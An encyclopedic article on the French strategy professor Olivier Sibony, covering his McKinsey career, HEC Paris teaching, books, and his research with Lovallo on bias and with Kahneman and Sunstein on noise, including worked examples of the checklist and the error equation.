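# Olivier Sibony: career and work on decision-making, from McKinsey to HEC Paris

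## Education, McKinsey and the move to teaching

Olivier Sibony (born 1967) is a French professor of strategy at the business school HEC Paris who writes about how companies make decisions and why they often make them badly. He came to teaching late, after spending most of his working life as a consultant at McKinsey & Company, and he began publishing on executives' errors while still working there. Outside France he is best known for *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

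Cognitive bias and noise are key terms in Sibony's work. A cognitive bias is a tendency of human judgement to err in a predictable direction. Sibony and his most frequent co-author, Dan Lovallo, a professor at the University of Sydney, define biases similarly in *The case for behavioral strategy* (Lovallo and Sibony, 2010), as "systematic tendencies to deviate from rational calculations". Noise is unwanted variability in judgements of the same problem. Suppose ten managers each estimate the cost of a factory that ends up costing €100 million. If nearly all of them say about €80 million, they share a bias. If their estimates range from €60 million to €140 million and average €100 million, the group has no bias but a lot of noise, and the company's budget will depend on which manager it asks.

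Behavioural strategy is the study of how the psychology of judgement affects companies' strategic decisions, such as which firm to buy or how to divide investment between divisions. In the 2010 McKinsey Quarterly article, the phrase meant a way of running a company, "a style of strategic decision making that incorporates the lessons of psychology". *Behavioral Strategy and the Strategic Decision Architecture of the Firm* (Sibony, Lovallo and Powell, 2017) instead uses it to mean an academic field. Its definition comes from a 2011 paper by Thomas Powell, Lovallo and Craig Fox, in which behavioural strategy "aims to bring realistic assumptions about human cognition, emotions, and social behavior" into the study and practice of management.

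Academics were using the name "behavioural strategy" before the 2010 article came out, though Sibony is sometimes credited as one of the first people to name the field. Sibony, Lovallo and Powell date the first workshops on it at the Academy of Management, the main scholarly association for the subject, to 2007. The three also report a search showing that Sibony was still early, since the phrase appeared in none of the articles the *Strategic Management Journal* published in 2010, compared with 4.6% in 2016. Lovallo and Powell, but not Sibony, sat on the nine-member committee that launched a behavioural strategy group within the Strategic Management Society in 2013. Sibony's role was probably to help bring the idea to executives while his co-authors built it up as a discipline. Foss, Mazzelli and Weber (2024), in *Behavioral Strategy*, count it among the most important currents in strategy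 research.

### HEC Paris and McKinsey

Sibony took his baccalauréat at the Lycée Louis-le-Grand in Paris and then attended preparatory classes at the Lycée Carnot. These classes train students for the entrance examinations of the grandes écoles, selective schools that are separate from the French universities. He graduated in 1988 from HEC Paris, one of the grandes écoles for business.

He joined McKinsey in 1991, became a partner in 1997 and a senior partner in 2004. On his faculty page, HEC Paris' *Olivier Sibony*, the school places him in the firm's Paris, New York and Brussels offices. Some shorter biographies drop Brussels. Hachette Book Group's *Olivier Sibony*, an author page from his American publisher, mentions only Paris and New York. Brussels belongs on the list, though: the author note that Lovallo and Sibony attached to their 2010 article has him as a director in the Brussels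 office at the time. ("Director" and "senior partner" are the same rank at McKinsey, which used the first title for a long time and then switched to the second. Biographies of Sibony use either.)

Large consultancies like McKinsey group their consultants both by the industry they serve and by the type of problem they work on, and call the second kind of group a practice. Sibony was a European leader of the consumer sector, and HEC Paris credits him with long experience in packaged consumer goods, luxury goods, retail and private equity. He was also global leader of the Corporate Strategy Practice. Business schools use "corporate strategy" to mean deciding which businesses a company should own and how much capital each should get, as opposed to how any one of them should compete in its market. It includes decisions about acquisitions, divestments and the yearly division of the investment budget,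 which Sibony keeps coming back to in his later writing on bias.

He also sat on the firm's global Partner Review Committee. HEC does not describe the role, but the name suggests that he spent part of his time reviewing other partners' work.

The records give no sign that McKinsey had a separate behavioural strategy practice or that Sibony ran one, although he published on the subject while he was there. HEC lists no such unit among his roles. Neither does *Olivier Sibony*, a short biography from Fondation Dauphine, the foundation attached to the university where he took his doctorate, which mentions the worldwide "Corporate Strategy" practice and the consumer goods sector. In *About Olivier*, the biography on his own website, he says he led the "Global Strategy Practice" and consumer goods and retail, and mentions no behavioural practice. Even the 2010 article, where a behavioural practice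 would be most likely to appear, is credited to the "Strategy Practice". McKinsey's strategy consultants did use the ideas with clients. Sibony, Lovallo and Powell give the firm as an example of a consultancy that applies behavioural decision theory (the experimental study of how people actually judge and choose) to investment decisions.

Sibony, his publisher and Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, all say he spent 25 years at McKinsey. HEC and the Fondation Dauphine instead give the dates 1991 to 2015, a difference of 24 years. The "25 years" is either rounded or counts both the first and last calendar years. Without the months, the actual time could be anywhere from a little over 23 years to 25, so it is better to cite the dates.

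### The doctorate

Sibony defended his doctoral thesis in management science in 2017, aged about fifty, two years after leaving McKinsey. Its French title begins *Comprendre et prévenir l'erreur récurrente* ("Understanding and preventing recurrent error"), and it is about what behavioural strategy can do about the mistakes companies keep making in strategic decisions. His supervisor was Stéphanie Dameron, a professor at Université Paris-Dauphine. DRM (2016), the university's management research centre, listed her in its December 2016 newsletter as head of a chair on economic intelligence and the strategies of organisations.

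Sibony was already publishing on decision-making and teaching at HEC Paris before he defended his doctoral thesis. In 2011, while a senior partner at McKinsey, which he left four years later, he published "Before You Make That Big Decision…" in *Harvard Business Review* with Kahneman and Lovallo. The magazine later featured the article on the cover of a collection of its ten best pieces on decision-making. HEC also lists two scholarly journal articles from before the defence, a 2015 study of strategic decisions with Massimo Garbuio and Lovallo and a 2016 article on the behavioural analysis of law with Geneviève Helleringer and Alberto Alemanno. By 2017 he had been teaching at HEC for two years.

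Sources name different universities for Sibony's PhD. Hachette's author page lists "Paris Sciences et Lettres University", while HEC and Sibony's own site list Université Paris-Dauphine. Both refer to the same degree, because Dauphine belongs to Paris Sciences et Lettres (PSL), a grouping of Parisian institutions. By the end of 2016, Dauphine's management researchers were running projects with PSL money and with teams from elsewhere in PSL. Fondation Dauphine uses the full name, "Université Paris Dauphine PSL". Sibony wrote and defended the thesis at Paris-Dauphine, so that is the more precise name.

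### Teaching at HEC Paris and elsewhere

He left McKinsey in 2015 and joined the HEC faculty that year as an affiliate professor. HEC has since removed that post from the list on his page, but Coursalytics' *Olivier Sibony*, a profile on a site that lists executive courses, has an earlier copy of the record that dates the post from 2015 to 2019. He was an associate professor on what HEC calls its education track in 2020 and has been a professor on the same track since 2021. The biography at the top of HEC's page still refers to his "role as Affiliate Professor", which may explain why so many conference and magazine biographies still use the old title.

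"Education track" presumably means that teaching weighs more than research in the post, though he has been affiliated since 2020 with GREGHEC, a research laboratory that HEC runs jointly with the CNRS, France's national research agency. His teaching load, as HEC describes it, looks like that of a strategy professor who used to be a consultant. He teaches business strategy and corporate strategy to MBA and Executive MBA students. He also leads an MBA workshop on problem solving and communication, the two skills that consultancies drill into their recruits. Only one listed course is named after his research field, an elective in behavioural strategy in the MIF, the school's master's programme in international finance.

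Since leaving McKinsey, he has also taught at London Business School, the École Polytechnique, IE in Madrid and ENA, the school that trained France's senior civil servants. Edge also lists the in-house universities of companies in France, Britain, the United States, Denmark, Israel and West Africa. He has continued to do some consulting, advising executives, speaking at and moderating board meetings, and sitting on corporate and investment boards. Companies pay him to help them adopt the procedures he recommends in print, which is a reason to examine the evidence separately from his advice, though not a reason to disbelieve him.

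He is an associate fellow of the Saïd Business School at Oxford. The school's profile *Andrew Gibbons* describes another associate fellow, an accredited executive coach who manages teams of coaches on its programmes for executives. This is only one case, but if it is typical, the school uses the fellowship to attach experienced practitioners to its courses, and Sibony's link to Oxford would be part-time. His full academic post is in Paris.

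### Honours

By a decree of 14 April 2017, France made Sibony a knight of the Legion of Honour, the order's lowest and usual entry rank. At HEC he won the 2020 Pierre Vernimmen–BNP Paribas Teaching Award, which the school lists under 2021.

Two of his books have also won prizes. In 2019 *Vous allez commettre une terrible erreur !* won the jury's grand prize in the ManpowerGroup foundation's annual competition for books on human resources. *About Olivier* calls this the prize for "best management book of the year", a slightly more generous description than the one in HEC's entry. In 2026 the Académie des sciences morales et politiques, one of the five academies of the Institut de France, gave the Émile Girardeau Prize to *Faut-il encore décider ?*, his book with Éric Hazan about decisions and artificial intelligence.

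### Books

Sibony writes books in French and English, and the translations can make their order hard to follow. The table lists each main book by the year of its first edition.

| Year | First edition | Co-authors | Edition in the other language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | *Réapprendre à décider* ("Learning to decide again") | | |
| 2018 | *Cracked It!* | Bernard Garrette, Corey Phelps | *Trouvez-moi la solution !* (2021) |
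| 2019 | *Vous allez commettre une terrible erreur !* | | *You're About to Make a Terrible Mistake!* (2020) |
| 2020 | *Vous allez redécouvrir le management !* ("You are going to rediscover management") | | |
| 2021 | *Noise* | Daniel Kahneman, Cass Sunstein | *Noise : pourquoi nous faisons des erreurs de jugement et comment les éviter* |
| 2025 | *La diversité n'est pas ce que vous croyez !* ("Diversity is not what you think") | | |
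| 2025 | *Faut-il encore décider ?* ("Do we still need to decide?") | Éric Hazan | |

He also contributed to the 2019 edition of *Strategor*, a standard French strategy textbook.

Sibony's book on bias was out in French by the spring of 2019, though English-language readers tend to date it to 2020, the year of the translation. Business Digest's *You can avoid making mistakes* summarises a lecture he gave on the book to human-resources managers on 11 April 2019. *Réapprendre à décider* came out earlier, in January 2015, the year he left McKinsey, so he must have written it as a consultant.

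*Cracked It!* teaches the working method of strategy consultants. It differs a little from the other books because it is about solving problems and hardly covers errors of judgement in the psychologist's sense. The chapters that HEC Paris lists go from five common pitfalls, through ways to structure or redefine a problem, to the "storyline" used to sell the answer to a client. The book is in effect the textbook for his MBA workshop.

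In his 2025 book on diversity, Sibony argues against the business case for it, the claim, common in corporate reports, that more diverse companies are more profitable. He sees no established link between a company's diversity and its overall performance, and he thinks mixed teams can do worse than uniform ones if nobody manages the friction between their members. He still thinks companies should pursue diversity, because he considers fairness reason enough, and he thinks a weak financial argument only gives opponents something to attack. He accepts that stereotypes are widespread and defends numerical targets. To improve decisions, he wants people who think about problems differently and procedures that get them to voice those differences before the group settles on an answer.

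## The work with Dan Lovallo on bias in company strategy

Dan Lovallo was studying executives' judgement long before he worked with Sibony. In 1993 he and Kahneman published a paper on why managers make bold forecasts but are cautious about individual risks, and in 2003 they wrote in *Harvard Business Review* about how optimism undermines executives' decisions. By 2006 Lovallo and Sibony were writing together in *McKinsey Quarterly*. In 2010, when Lovallo was also advising McKinsey, he and Sibony tried to measure how much good decision-making is worth to a company.

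### The 2010 survey

Lovallo and Sibony collected managers' accounts of 1,048 major decisions from the previous five years, including acquisitions, new products and large capital expenditures. The managers reported how far they had applied 17 practices. Eight concerned the quantity and detail of the analysis, such as building a detailed financial model. The other nine concerned the process, such as whether the team had openly discussed the main uncertainties or had heard views that contradicted the senior leader's. The managers also rated each decision's results for revenue, profitability, market share and productivity.

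Lovallo and Sibony then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much of the variation in one quantity goes with variation in others. Process accounted for 53% of the variation, analysis for 8%, and industry and company features, such as available capital, for 39%. They report the ratio of process to analysis, about 6.6, as "a factor of six".

These three percentages are presumably shares of the variation the model explained, since they add up to 100% and no model of survey answers explains every difference between good and bad decisions. Lovallo and Sibony do not report how much the model explained. If it explained 30% of the variation, process would account for about 16% of the whole.

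The gap between process and analysis is also much smaller when measured by return on investment. Decisions in the top quarter for process returned 6.9 percentage points more than those in the bottom quarter, 1.3 times the 5.3-point difference for analysis. Only 673 of the decisions, about two-thirds, had the data for this calculation. The two gains also overlap, because almost no decision with a very strong process had very poor analysis. Lovallo and Sibony think this is because a good process exposes poor analysis. That is plausible, but the overlap also makes it harder to separate the two effects with a regression.

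A year later, *Before You Make That Big Decision* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011) gave a slightly higher figure, citing a study of more than 1,000 investments that found returns "up to seven percentage points higher" where organisations worked at reducing bias. The earlier figure of 6.9 points is the gap between the best and worst quarters of the 673 decisions, which is more than most companies could hope to gain.

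The larger problem is that each manager both described the process and judged the result, which they already knew when the survey began. People who know that a project succeeded tend to remember the discussion before it as open and careful. Lovallo and Sibony raise this problem in a footnote and call it the halo effect, as the business professor Phil Rosenzweig does. To reduce it, they asked managers to think of a typical decision process and list several decisions before choosing one, and they left the performance questions until the end. This probably stopped some managers from choosing their proudest success, but the managers still knew how the decision had turned out.

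The halo effect may also have favoured process over analysis. Records can show whether a company built a detailed financial model, but whether the team really explored the uncertainties depends on the manager's memory, so knowing the outcome could more easily bias the answer. Lovallo and Sibony had also chosen the process practices because research and their own experience suggested that these practices countered bias. They mention no such filter for the analytical practices.

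In *Les « études » ne sont pas ce que vous croyez* ("'Studies' are not what you think"), Sibony (2025) gives ten questions to ask when an article claims that "studies show" something. The 2010 survey passes the one on sample size. It does worse on whether the same source would have published the opposite conclusion, since McKinsey sells advice on strategy and had little to gain from reporting that process makes no difference. It also does badly on causality. Lovallo and Sibony write that moving from the bottom to the top quarter "improved" a company's return, but they compared different decisions and did not follow any company as it changed. The causation could run the other way, with profitable companies having more time for debate.

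In the survey, managers who recalled open debate also tended to recall better results. That is a good reason to test the practices properly, but the 6.9-point figure is not reliable enough to use in a business plan.

### Five families of bias

In the same article, Lovallo and Sibony sorted the biases they considered most common and most damaging in business into five families. They wanted a vocabulary for executives to use in meetings, and they did not report how often each bias occurs.

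Pattern-recognition biases lead people to see patterns that aren't there, often because a new situation reminds them of an old one. At WebTV, a start-up, executives argued over whether to make their own hardware. Those with software backgrounds feared building it, while those from hardware companies feared handing control to contractors. The argument became easier to resolve once they saw that their careers had shaped their preferences. They hired contractors and set up a backup production line in Mexico, which they needed when the contractors missed the Christmas season.

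Action-oriented biases make people act with too little thought, usually because they are too optimistic or forget that competitors will respond. For example, a sales team might propose cutting all its prices without asking whether rivals will cut theirs too. Companies often encourage these biases by approving a confident executive's plan over one from an executive who lists the risks.

Stability biases keep companies doing what they did before. Lovallo and Sibony report that, over 15 years, a business unit's share of the capital budget correlated almost perfectly with its share the year before. They treat this as a warning sign only where the units' prospects have changed, since a stable budget is sensible if the opportunities are stable. One of their remedies is to cut every unit's budget by a fixed percentage, such as 10%, to free money for better uses.

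Interest biases arise when people's incentives conflict with the company's. Salespeople who earn commission on revenue may recommend lower prices even if profits fall. Lovallo and Sibony include this among the biases because people often hold self-serving views sincerely, though an economist would call it an incentive problem rather than a cognitive bias. They suggest writing down the criteria for a decision in advance, so that people cannot change them later to suit the option they prefer.

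Social biases come from preferring harmony to conflict. In "sunflower management", a group aligns with its leader's opinion, even if it has only guessed what that opinion is. One company Lovallo and Sibony know of brings in outsiders every year to challenge its business units' plans.

Action-oriented and stability biases push in opposite directions, which makes it easy to explain any failure afterwards, as overconfidence if the company was bold or fear of loss if it was timid. Sibony and Lovallo partly addressed this problem in their 2017 article with Thomas Powell, *Behavioral Strategy and the Strategic Decision Architecture of the Firm*, by making testable predictions about which bias will dominate in which situation. They expect companies to take too much risk on large, one-off bets and too little in a series of small ones.

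### The 12-question checklist

Teams usually prepare the big proposals that a chief executive reviews, and Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony designed their 2011 checklist for those reviews. The reviewer asks herself questions 1 to 3, partly because asking people about their self-interest sounds like an accusation. She asks the team questions 4 to 9 and uses questions 10 to 12 to examine the proposal.

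| | Question, in short | Bias | What the reviewer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Does the team stand to gain? | Self-interest | Reads with extra care, especially for optimism |
| 2 | Has the team fallen in love with the idea? | Affect heuristic (playing down the risks of what one likes) | Applies the whole list strictly |
| 3 | Did anyone disagree? | Groupthink | Looks for dissenters, privately if necessary |
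| 4 | Does the case rest on one memorable success? | Saliency | Asks for more comparisons |
| 5 | Were there credible alternatives? | Confirmation bias | Asks for other options |
| 6 | What would we want to know if we decided again in a year? | Availability | Lists the data that such decisions need |
| 7 | Where did the numbers come from? | Anchoring | Gets an estimate by another method |
| 8 | Is the team assuming that success in one area carries over to another? | Halo effect | Asks for further examples |
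| 9 | Is the team attached to past decisions? | Sunk costs | Looks at the case as a new chief executive would |
| 10 | Is the main forecast too optimistic? | Overconfidence, neglect of competitors | Compares it with similar projects |
| 11 | Is the worst case bad enough? | Disaster neglect | Has the team hold a premortem |
| 12 | Is the team too cautious? | Loss aversion | Shares the risk or removes it |

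Suppose the snacks division of a food company wants to buy a smaller rival for €400 million. The division's team thinks the rival is worth €300 million on its own. It also expects the merger to save €20 million a year and values those savings at eight times that amount, or €160 million. The rival would then be worth €460 million to the buyer, €60 million more than the price.

The chief executive starts with question 1. The head of snacks would run the combined business, so she reads the forecasts with extra care. On question 4, the team's only evidence for the savings is a single merger that went well, so she asks for six more (Lovallo and Sibony recommend at least six comparable cases). In those six, the buyers achieved on average half of the savings they had forecast. Halving the forecast here leaves savings of €10 million a year, worth €80 million at the same multiple, so the rival is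 now worth €380 million, €20 million less than the price. When she asks question 7, she learns that the €400 million was the seller's opening demand. On question 6, the team admits that it has not checked how much the rival sells to its largest supermarket customer. She could still buy the company, but for no more than €380 million and only after reading the sales contract with that customer.

The method depends on the reviewer being independent of the team. If she chose the team's members for their known opinions, or hinted that she wanted the deal, Kahneman and colleagues would count her as part of the team and have someone else do the review. They recommend the checklist for decisions that are both important and recurring, and want reviewers to go through all of it every time.

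As evidence that checklists work, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony cite the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which greatly reduced complications and deaths when doctors followed it completely. But whether a team has fallen in love with its idea is a question with no definite answer, unlike whether a patient has allergies. Their business evidence is the 2010 survey and the stories of three executives, under changed names, who all avoided serious problems. They don't compare companies that used the checklist with companies that didn't. The three later wrote a stricter procedure, the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which splits a decision into separate assessments.

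### Decision architecture

Kahneman and colleagues ask the reviewer to look for other people's biases because they think nobody can reliably find their own. Fast, intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System One, makes one coherent story out of the available evidence and suppresses the alternatives. Someone reading a business magazine takes "bank" to mean a financial institution and doesn't notice having ruled out the side of a river. People usually know when slow, deliberate thinking (System Two) fails, such as when they get stuck on a hard sum, but a mistaken intuition feels the same as a correct one.

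Experience doesn't seem to cure this. Lovallo and Sibony cite a 1965 study in which drivers hospitalized after accidents they had caused overrated their driving as much as other people do. Knowing about the problem isn't enough either. In a McKinsey Quarterly conversation with Chip Heath, who has also written on decision-making, Sibony said that he and others had not got this point across well enough.

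In his thesis, Sibony had asked how behavioural strategy could help companies prevent such mistakes. In *California Management Review* in December 2017, he, Lovallo and Powell answered that the field should stop concentrating on individuals. People can't easily drop their biases, and often don't want to, because they get comfort or practical value from them. The evidence for biases is also statistical, so researchers know that chief executives tend to overestimate the extra revenue from an acquisition, but can't tell whether a particular chief executive is doing so. Rivalries, incentives and procedures also shape a company's decision, so it is not the sum of its managers' biases.

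Sibony, Lovallo and Powell propose decision architecture, which means deliberately designing how an organisation makes decisions so that individual biases do less harm. Requiring several levels of approval for a factory can reduce the effect of one manager's favouritism, but too many levels can make a company more risk-averse than anyone who works there. For a yes-or-no investment, executives mainly need to control risk. When they divide a budget, they need to control how readily money moves. For an open question, such as how to respond to a new technology, they need to control how many new ideas they consider. The three list seven things to adjust: how formal the procedure is, how many levels must approve, what information a proposal needs, who takes part, what interests they bring, how they debate, and what rule determines the decision.

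Their best example is a private-equity firm that found its past investments too risky. Any two of the twelve members of its investment committee could block a proposal, so the firm tried to be stricter by letting a single member block one. The committee then approved more risky deals, because a lone objector had to stand against eleven colleagues and most people preferred to keep quiet. When the firm instead required four objections, members began to form coalitions and argue, and the firm was happier with the risks it took. The account doesn't name the firm or give any figures, so it is weak evidence that the final rule led to better investments, though it is better evidence that sensible people can get these rules wrong.

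A manager might object that her executives aren't biased, so the new procedures would overcorrect. Sibony, Lovallo and Powell reply that the company should measure its results. If it keeps hitting its targets for risk, movement of money and new ideas, either its executives are fairly unbiased or its procedures are already working. This test is reasonable for a bank that makes thousands of loans, but a company that makes one large acquisition every few years would need decades to collect enough cases to tell bias from bad luck.

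Sibony brought the argument to a wider readership in his book *You're About to Make a Terrible Mistake!*. The book's main advice, as quoted by the investment firm Qualgro, is "deciding how to decide". According to Business Digest, Sibony said in his 2019 lecture on the book that people could not get rid of their biases, but that a good method and the support of a group would help them gain some distance from those biases.

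### The premortem and the case for intuition

The premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, is a small piece of decision architecture. Before a company commits itself, team members imagine that the plan has already failed badly and make up a story about how it happened. In the snacks acquisition, one person might write that the rival's founders left within six months, and another that the supermarket moved its business to a competitor. The team then decides whether it can reduce these risks or should reconsider the deal.

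The premortem probably works by changing what counts as being helpful. In an ordinary meeting, a person with doubts has to challenge a plan that colleagues have worked on for months, like the lone objector at the private-equity firm. In a premortem, the leader has asked everyone for reasons to expect failure, so the doubter is only doing what was asked. Assuming that the plan has failed also leads people to consider outcomes worse than the mild "worst case" that teams usually prepare.

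Neither the 2010 nor the 2011 article cites a test of the premortem. A team that holds one will almost certainly list more risks, but it may not choose better projects. For decision architecture in general, Sibony, Lovallo and Powell cite research suggesting that changing the setting in which people decide works better than trying to remove their biases. They don't present group discussion as a cure in itself, and cite a study of stock-market investors in which groups could choose worse shares because the reasons for choosing them were easy to defend.

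A more basic objection is that intuition and rules of thumb often work. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple rules can match or beat elaborate analysis, and Klein himself is known for defending expert intuition. Lovallo and Sibony concede that an experienced executive can be right to take pride in recognising patterns, that consensus is often a condition of success, and that it makes sense to leave alone what already works.

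They reply that the executive can't tell on her own which of her intuitions to trust. If she used the procedures only when she felt unsure, she would seldom use them when she was overconfident. So they want companies to build the techniques into regular procedures, such as the approval of capital investments, but not to apply them to minor decisions. The reply is strongest for rare decisions. A manager who sets prices every week soon learns whether her instincts are good, but one who makes three big acquisitions in a career has little chance to find out. The reply doesn't show that a procedure would beat a good expert in any given case, and following one still takes time.

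### Diversity without the business case

Sibony's 2025 book on diversity extends this work to hiring and promotion. In a supplement to the book, a guide to reading studies, he explains how honest people come to believe the business case for diversity, which he rejects. He imagines a team of consultants who want to show that companies with more women in senior management earn more. They start with the 40 companies in France's main share index and find no link. So they add companies, average profits over several years, switch to share prices and allow for a delay, until the points on the graph line up.

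Each of these choices is defensible, but with enough attempts chance alone will produce a link. Sibony compares this to drawing from an urn with 49 red balls and one green. The chance of drawing the green ball in a single draw is 2%, but someone who puts the ball back each time and draws 30 times has about a 45% chance of seeing it at least once. Presenting only the successful draw would be misleading. He doubts that organisations such as McKinsey, his former employer, would have published a report finding that diversity made no difference.

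He doesn't claim to have proved that diversity has no effect, and he accepts that failing to find a link doesn't rule one out. He prefers meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and cites, for example, the finding that the most diverse companies perform no differently from the rest.

The sociologist Laure Bereni also criticises the business case, from a progressive position, in *Diversity Wins?*. Sibony would rather rest the argument on ethics alone, but an appeal to fairness may not persuade the clients in his own example. His imaginary consultants begin their study because these clients say that diversity is a fine thing but they already have a business to run.

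His practical advice follows from decision architecture. In *La diversité n'est pas ce que vous croyez !*, Sibony argues that diversity training doesn't work and offers 33 ideas for changing how companies recruit, evaluate and organise people. He is especially wary of selecting leaders for "potential" or "charisma". He suggests that if a leadership team has few or no women, the men on it may not be the best available either, because the company is probably choosing badly in general. Better selection could make the team more diverse and more capable. This is close to the business case for diversity that he rejects, but here the improvement comes from better selection, so a company that added women without changing how it chooses leaders would have no reason to expect higher profits.

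## The work with Kahneman and Sunstein on noise

Sibony's work with Lovallo is mostly about bias. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a joint interview with Kahneman, he told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that when he tried to help companies with bias, he often found that its effects looked random rather than predictable. Kahneman had come across the same problem around 2014, at an insurance company whose experts gave very different answers to the same technical questions. After Kahneman's death in 2024, Sibony told Fortune India that he realised, when Kahneman described this to him, that he had often seen it at his own clients and had missed its significance.

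Sibony and Kahneman began their research around 2016, unsure whether they had enough for more than a paper, according to HEC Paris' *HEC Academic Makes Noise with Study on Flaw in Human Judgment*. About two years later they invited Sunstein to join them because they needed a legal scholar who knew government. Sunstein had already worked with Kahneman on how people decide punishments. Sibony was still little known in America, and Cowen (2018), in *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, introduced him only as "a brilliant Frenchman you haven't heard of".

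Sibony's parts of *Noise* are hard to identify. Each author first drafted chapters close to his own expertise, but they rewrote one another's work so much that Sibony says he can rarely remember who wrote what. He calls himself the team's "official optimist", who reminded Kahneman how far they had come whenever Kahneman thought the book would fail. Linnea Gandhi, the project's chief of staff, managed the work, did research and edited the text, according to Behavioral Grooves' *Behind NOISE and Beyond The Book*. Sibony's clearest contribution is probably to the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which he published with Kahneman and Lovallo two years before the book.

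### The error equation

The book's case for taking noise seriously rests on a formula from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here means the average error, whatever its cause, and noise means the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread around that average. If the right answer is 10 and four judges say 8, 10, 12 and 14, the bias is 1 and the noise is about 2.2.

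| Judgement | Error | Error squared | Distance from the average error | Distance squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −2 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| **Average** | **1** | **6** | **0** | **5** |

The bias is 1. The variance is 5, so the noise, which is its square root, is about 2.2. The mean squared error is 6, the squared bias (1²) plus the variance (5). It always equals this sum because each error is the average error plus a difference from it, and those differences average to zero.

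Eliminating the four judges' bias would reduce the mean squared error only from 6 to 5, while halving their noise would reduce it to 2.25. If their bias were large and their noise small, reducing bias would help more. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation was "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it treats noise the same way as bias. He suspected that noise was often the bigger problem.

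According to Sibony, the most common mistake about noise is to think that random errors cancel out. A company that bids too high for half of its acquisition targets and too low for the other half bids the right price on average, but it loses money on the deals it wins and misses the others.

A company can measure noise, unlike bias, without knowing the right answer. If the right answer above were 20, the bias would change from 1 to −9, but the judgements would be just as spread out. A company can therefore measure the noise in its forecasts years before it learns whether they were correct. But low noise doesn't mean the forecasts are good, since everyone may be making the same mistake.

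### Level, stable pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "system noise" to mean the total variability among people who do the same job, and they split it into parts. Suppose two judges sentence the same fraudster and the same burglar. Judge Adams gives the fraudster three years and Judge Baker gives the fraudster seven, but both give the burglar five.

Baker's average sentence is six years and Adams's is four. This difference in general severity is level noise. The two agree about the burglar but differ by four years about the fraudster, because Baker takes fraud more seriously. If they would differ in the same way next month, this is stable pattern noise. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as Adams giving the same fraudster four years on another day because of mood or the weather. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) recounts from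 the book that fingerprint examiners sometimes change their conclusions when they see the same prints again weeks later.

Level noise and pattern noise combine by adding their squares, as bias and noise do. In the example, the sentences for fraud are each two years from their average, and those for burglary don't differ, so the variance is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2. The judges' own averages are each one year from the overall average of five, so level noise accounts for 1 of the 2 and pattern noise for the rest. To find out how much of the pattern noise is stable, a researcher would have to show each judge the same case twice without the judge recognising it.

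The book tentatively ranks stable pattern noise as usually the largest part of noise and occasion noise as the smallest. There are exceptions, such as asylum cases, where some judges are much more lenient than others. If the ranking is right, most noise comes from people weighing the details of a case differently, so telling severe judges to be milder would remove only a minority of it.

Sibony uses performance reviews as an example. He says that only about a quarter of an employee's rating reflects actual performance, and the rest depends on how generous or strict the rater is, the rater's mood and the rater's personal reaction to the employee.

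### The insurance audit

In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same cases independently. At the insurance company, staff wrote realistic cases in which financial firms wanted cover against fraud, a routine but expensive risk. About 50 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, read the cases and put a dollar figure on each.

Kahneman also asked the executives how much they expected the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters to differ, as a percentage of the pair's average. They expected about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so half of the pairs were at least that far apart. For example, premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their average of $13,100. These two premiums are typical, although Insurance Thought Leadership, an industry website, presents them as an extreme case.

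The median for the company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, was 43%, according to strategy+business. Kahneman had told Cowen 58%, apparently from memory. One senior executive guessed that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost customers and underpriced contracts, but the audit didn't measure this.

The 55% figure is more informative than the contrast with 10%. When the authors asked 828 executives in various industries the same kind of question, the median answer was again 10%. Executives in such different businesses probably weren't estimating the noise in their own, and 10% may be what sounds tolerable. The audit used written cases. On real cases, underwriters might differ less, since they can consult colleagues, or more, since they also have to decide what information to collect.

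Accounts differ on who ran the audit. Kahneman describes it as his own experiment, and Sibony remembers hearing about the company from him. But strategy+business credits two of the book's three authors, and Sibony told HEC Paris that "we measured" the differences. Kahneman's first article on noise, published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, had three co-authors, including Gandhi but not Sibony. Kahneman clearly led the work at the insurer, but Sibony's part in it is uncertain.

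Other audits have found similar or larger differences. After Sibony and his co-authors presented their findings to an investment firm, its leaders asked all their analysts to value one company from the same accounts, and any two valuations differed by 44% on average. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, a more recent study of the disease risks of moving wild animals for conservation, experts' best estimates differed by 95% to 151% on average. Much of this noise remained after the experts had discussed the questions and revised their answers, and sometimes it grew, so managers can't count on a meeting to settle such disagreements. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the insurer's, because this measure rises quickly when the numbers are small. Two experts who put a risk at 1% and 5% differ by 133%.

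### Decision hygiene

Sibony and his co-authors recommend "decision hygiene", general procedures that reduce errors without anyone having to identify them first. They compare it to hand-washing, which protects against germs that nobody has identified. With the 2011 checklist, by contrast, people look for particular biases one at a time.

The easiest way to reduce noise is to average several independent judgements. Averaging four halves the noise, and Google has at least four people assess each job candidate separately. Kahneman told Cowen that 12 underwriters would eliminate the noise, but by the same arithmetic they would reduce it by about 71%. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. People also have to make their judgements before they discuss them. Sibony says that if three colleagues forecast inflation and the boss speaks first, the others will drift towards her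 number.

He also recommends relative scales. Two managers may disagree about whether Julia's relationship skills deserve a "four", but if they both know Julia and Claudia, they will probably agree on which is better. Companies can also choose people with better judgement, or replace human judgement with a rule or an algorithm. Sibony accepts that reducing noise isn't always worthwhile, but he thinks it probably is when a company decides how much to offer for another company.

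Most of the decisions Sibony had studied with Lovallo were large and rare, and nobody can audit a decision that one chief executive makes once. Kahneman reasonably responds that a procedure that improves repeated decisions should improve unique ones too.

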